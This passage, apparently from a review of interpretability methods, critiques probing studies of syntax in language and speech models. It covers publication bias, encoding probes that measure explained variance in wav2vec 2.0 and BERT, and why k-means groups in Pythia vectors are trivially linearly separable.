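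The literature as a whole shows a similar mismatch between probing results and model behaviour. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Success rates varied little between phenomena, although models' behaviour clearly varies between them.

Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive findings more often than negative ones, could explain part of this. Suppose researchers publish every success but only one in three of the other results. A true success rate of 65% would then appear as about 85%. True rates of 60% and 80% for two phenomena would appear as 82% and 92%, halving the difference between them.

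However, we would expect high success rates even without such bias, because the model's vectors preserve so much of the text that a probe can often find a property to some extent. The review recorded only whether each study found the information, had mixed results or failed. The 85% is therefore good evidence that syntactic information is widely decodable, but weak evidence that models handle different parts of syntax equally well.

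### Predicting vectors from properties

An ordinary probe cannot show how much of a representation a property accounts for. For example, the probes in *Beyond Decodability* identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and phones with 70.3% in the speech model wav2vec 2.0, each at its best layer. We cannot conclude that speaker identity accounts for more of the representation, because the two tasks have different labels and levels of difficulty.

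The study's "encoding probe" reverses the direction. It uses linear regression to predict the model's vectors from several properties at once, then leaves one out and checks how much worse the prediction gets. The measure is the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − R²,

and the contribution of a property is

UV without the property − UV with all properties.

Suppose the full set of properties leaves 0.40 of the variance unexplained. This rises to 0.45 without word meaning, 0.42 without grammar, and 0.70 without either. Word meaning then explains 0.05 of the variance that no other property can, and grammar explains 0.02. Removing both raises the unexplained variance by 0.30, so the other 0.23 is variance that either one can explain. An ordinary probe for grammar could succeed using this shared part alone.

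For speech, the researchers predicted the vectors of single frames from acoustic measurements, phone probabilities, the speaker's identity, grammatical features and word vectors. In the basic wav2vec 2.0 model, acoustics and phones each contributed more to the prediction than the speaker's identity did, the reverse of what the two accuracies might suggest. Training the model to recognise speech reduced the speaker's contribution further.

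A version that the researchers trained to identify speakers gave the clearest contrast. In its upper layers, the speaker's identity accounted for nearly everything the regression could explain, and removing phones made almost no difference, yet a standard probe could still predict phones from those layers. But the researchers trained this model on the same set of recordings they used for the probe. A public model trained to identify other speakers gave results much like the basic model's, so the finding may not hold for new voices.

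In a second experiment, *Beyond Decodability* compared grammatical features with fastText word vectors. Leaving out either set worsened the predictions in BERT and in the speech models, but leaving out the word vectors worsened them more. The researchers conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what word information can explain.

The "syntactic" features weaken that conclusion because they include the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, along with parts of speech, dependency labels and tree depth. BERT receives each token's position directly through its position embeddings, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax may come from a surface property. Removing position and length one at a time would show how much.

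The size of each feature set also affects the comparison. When the researchers compressed the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the number of acoustic measurements, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution on average. With 10 dimensions, the vectors kept 29%. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of the same property across models more than rankings of different properties.

An encoding probe measures how much variance a property explains, which is different from how much the model uses the property. In a study of ambiguous words, Scott and colleagues found that small differences between late-layer vectors determined the output. An encoding probe would give such differences little weight. However, it separates overlapping properties better than two independent probes can.

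### Finding only what one looks for

All these methods start from properties the researcher has chosen. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked what happens when the chosen distinction does not exist. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five constructions and looked for further divisions that linguists would not recognise. A construction is a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning, such as the double object in "I faxed you the promotional".

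Dunn and Eida first gave GPT-4 an invented name, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction", with an example sentence. GPT-4 had to pick the three sentences out of six that matched, although all six belonged to the same real construction. Its groupings were 90% to 95% consistent across different examples. Dunn and Eida conclude that a linguist who had proposed the invented construction would have found it confirmed.

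That consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the study gives no figure for random sorting. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts of six sentences. Each prompt contains 15 pairs, which makes 1,500 in total, but 100 sentences can form 4,950 different pairs. If the sentences were drawn evenly, most pairs that appeared would appear only once. Unless the analysis excluded these pairs, they would count as perfectly consistent whatever GPT-4 answered.

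The second experiment used sentence vectors from Pythia-1.4B. A linear classifier told the five real constructions apart with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.93. Dunn and Eida then used k-means, a clustering method, to split the sentences of each construction into two groups, and trained a classifier to tell these groups apart. It scored 0.94 to 0.99, higher than on the real constructions. For passives, the method produced only one group, so there was nothing to classify. When they subtracted the vector of a shuffled version of each sentence to reduce the influence of its words, the classifier still scored 0.93 to 0.99 on the k-means groups.

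The high scores follow largely from the method. K-means assigns a vector x to whichever of two group averages, c₁ or c₂, is closer. It chooses the first when ‖x − c₁‖² < ‖x − c₂‖², which simplifies to

2x · (c₂ − c₁) < ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖².

This rule is linear, so a linear classifier could learn it and recover the two groups from almost any set of vectors, including ones with no grammatical information. The groups may reflect topic, style or some mixture of other features, so the experiment does not show that Pythia has learned constructions unknown to people.

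A high probe score does not confirm that a researcher's labels describe a real grammatical category, because the labels may just happen to line up with some large difference between the vectors. A control with random labels would not expose this problem, because such labels are hard to predict for new sentences. A better control would be a second division of the same sentences, for example by topic or length, that the vectors reflect equally well. Researchers could then change the vectors along each division and check whether only changes to the supposed construction affect the grammar of the model's output.
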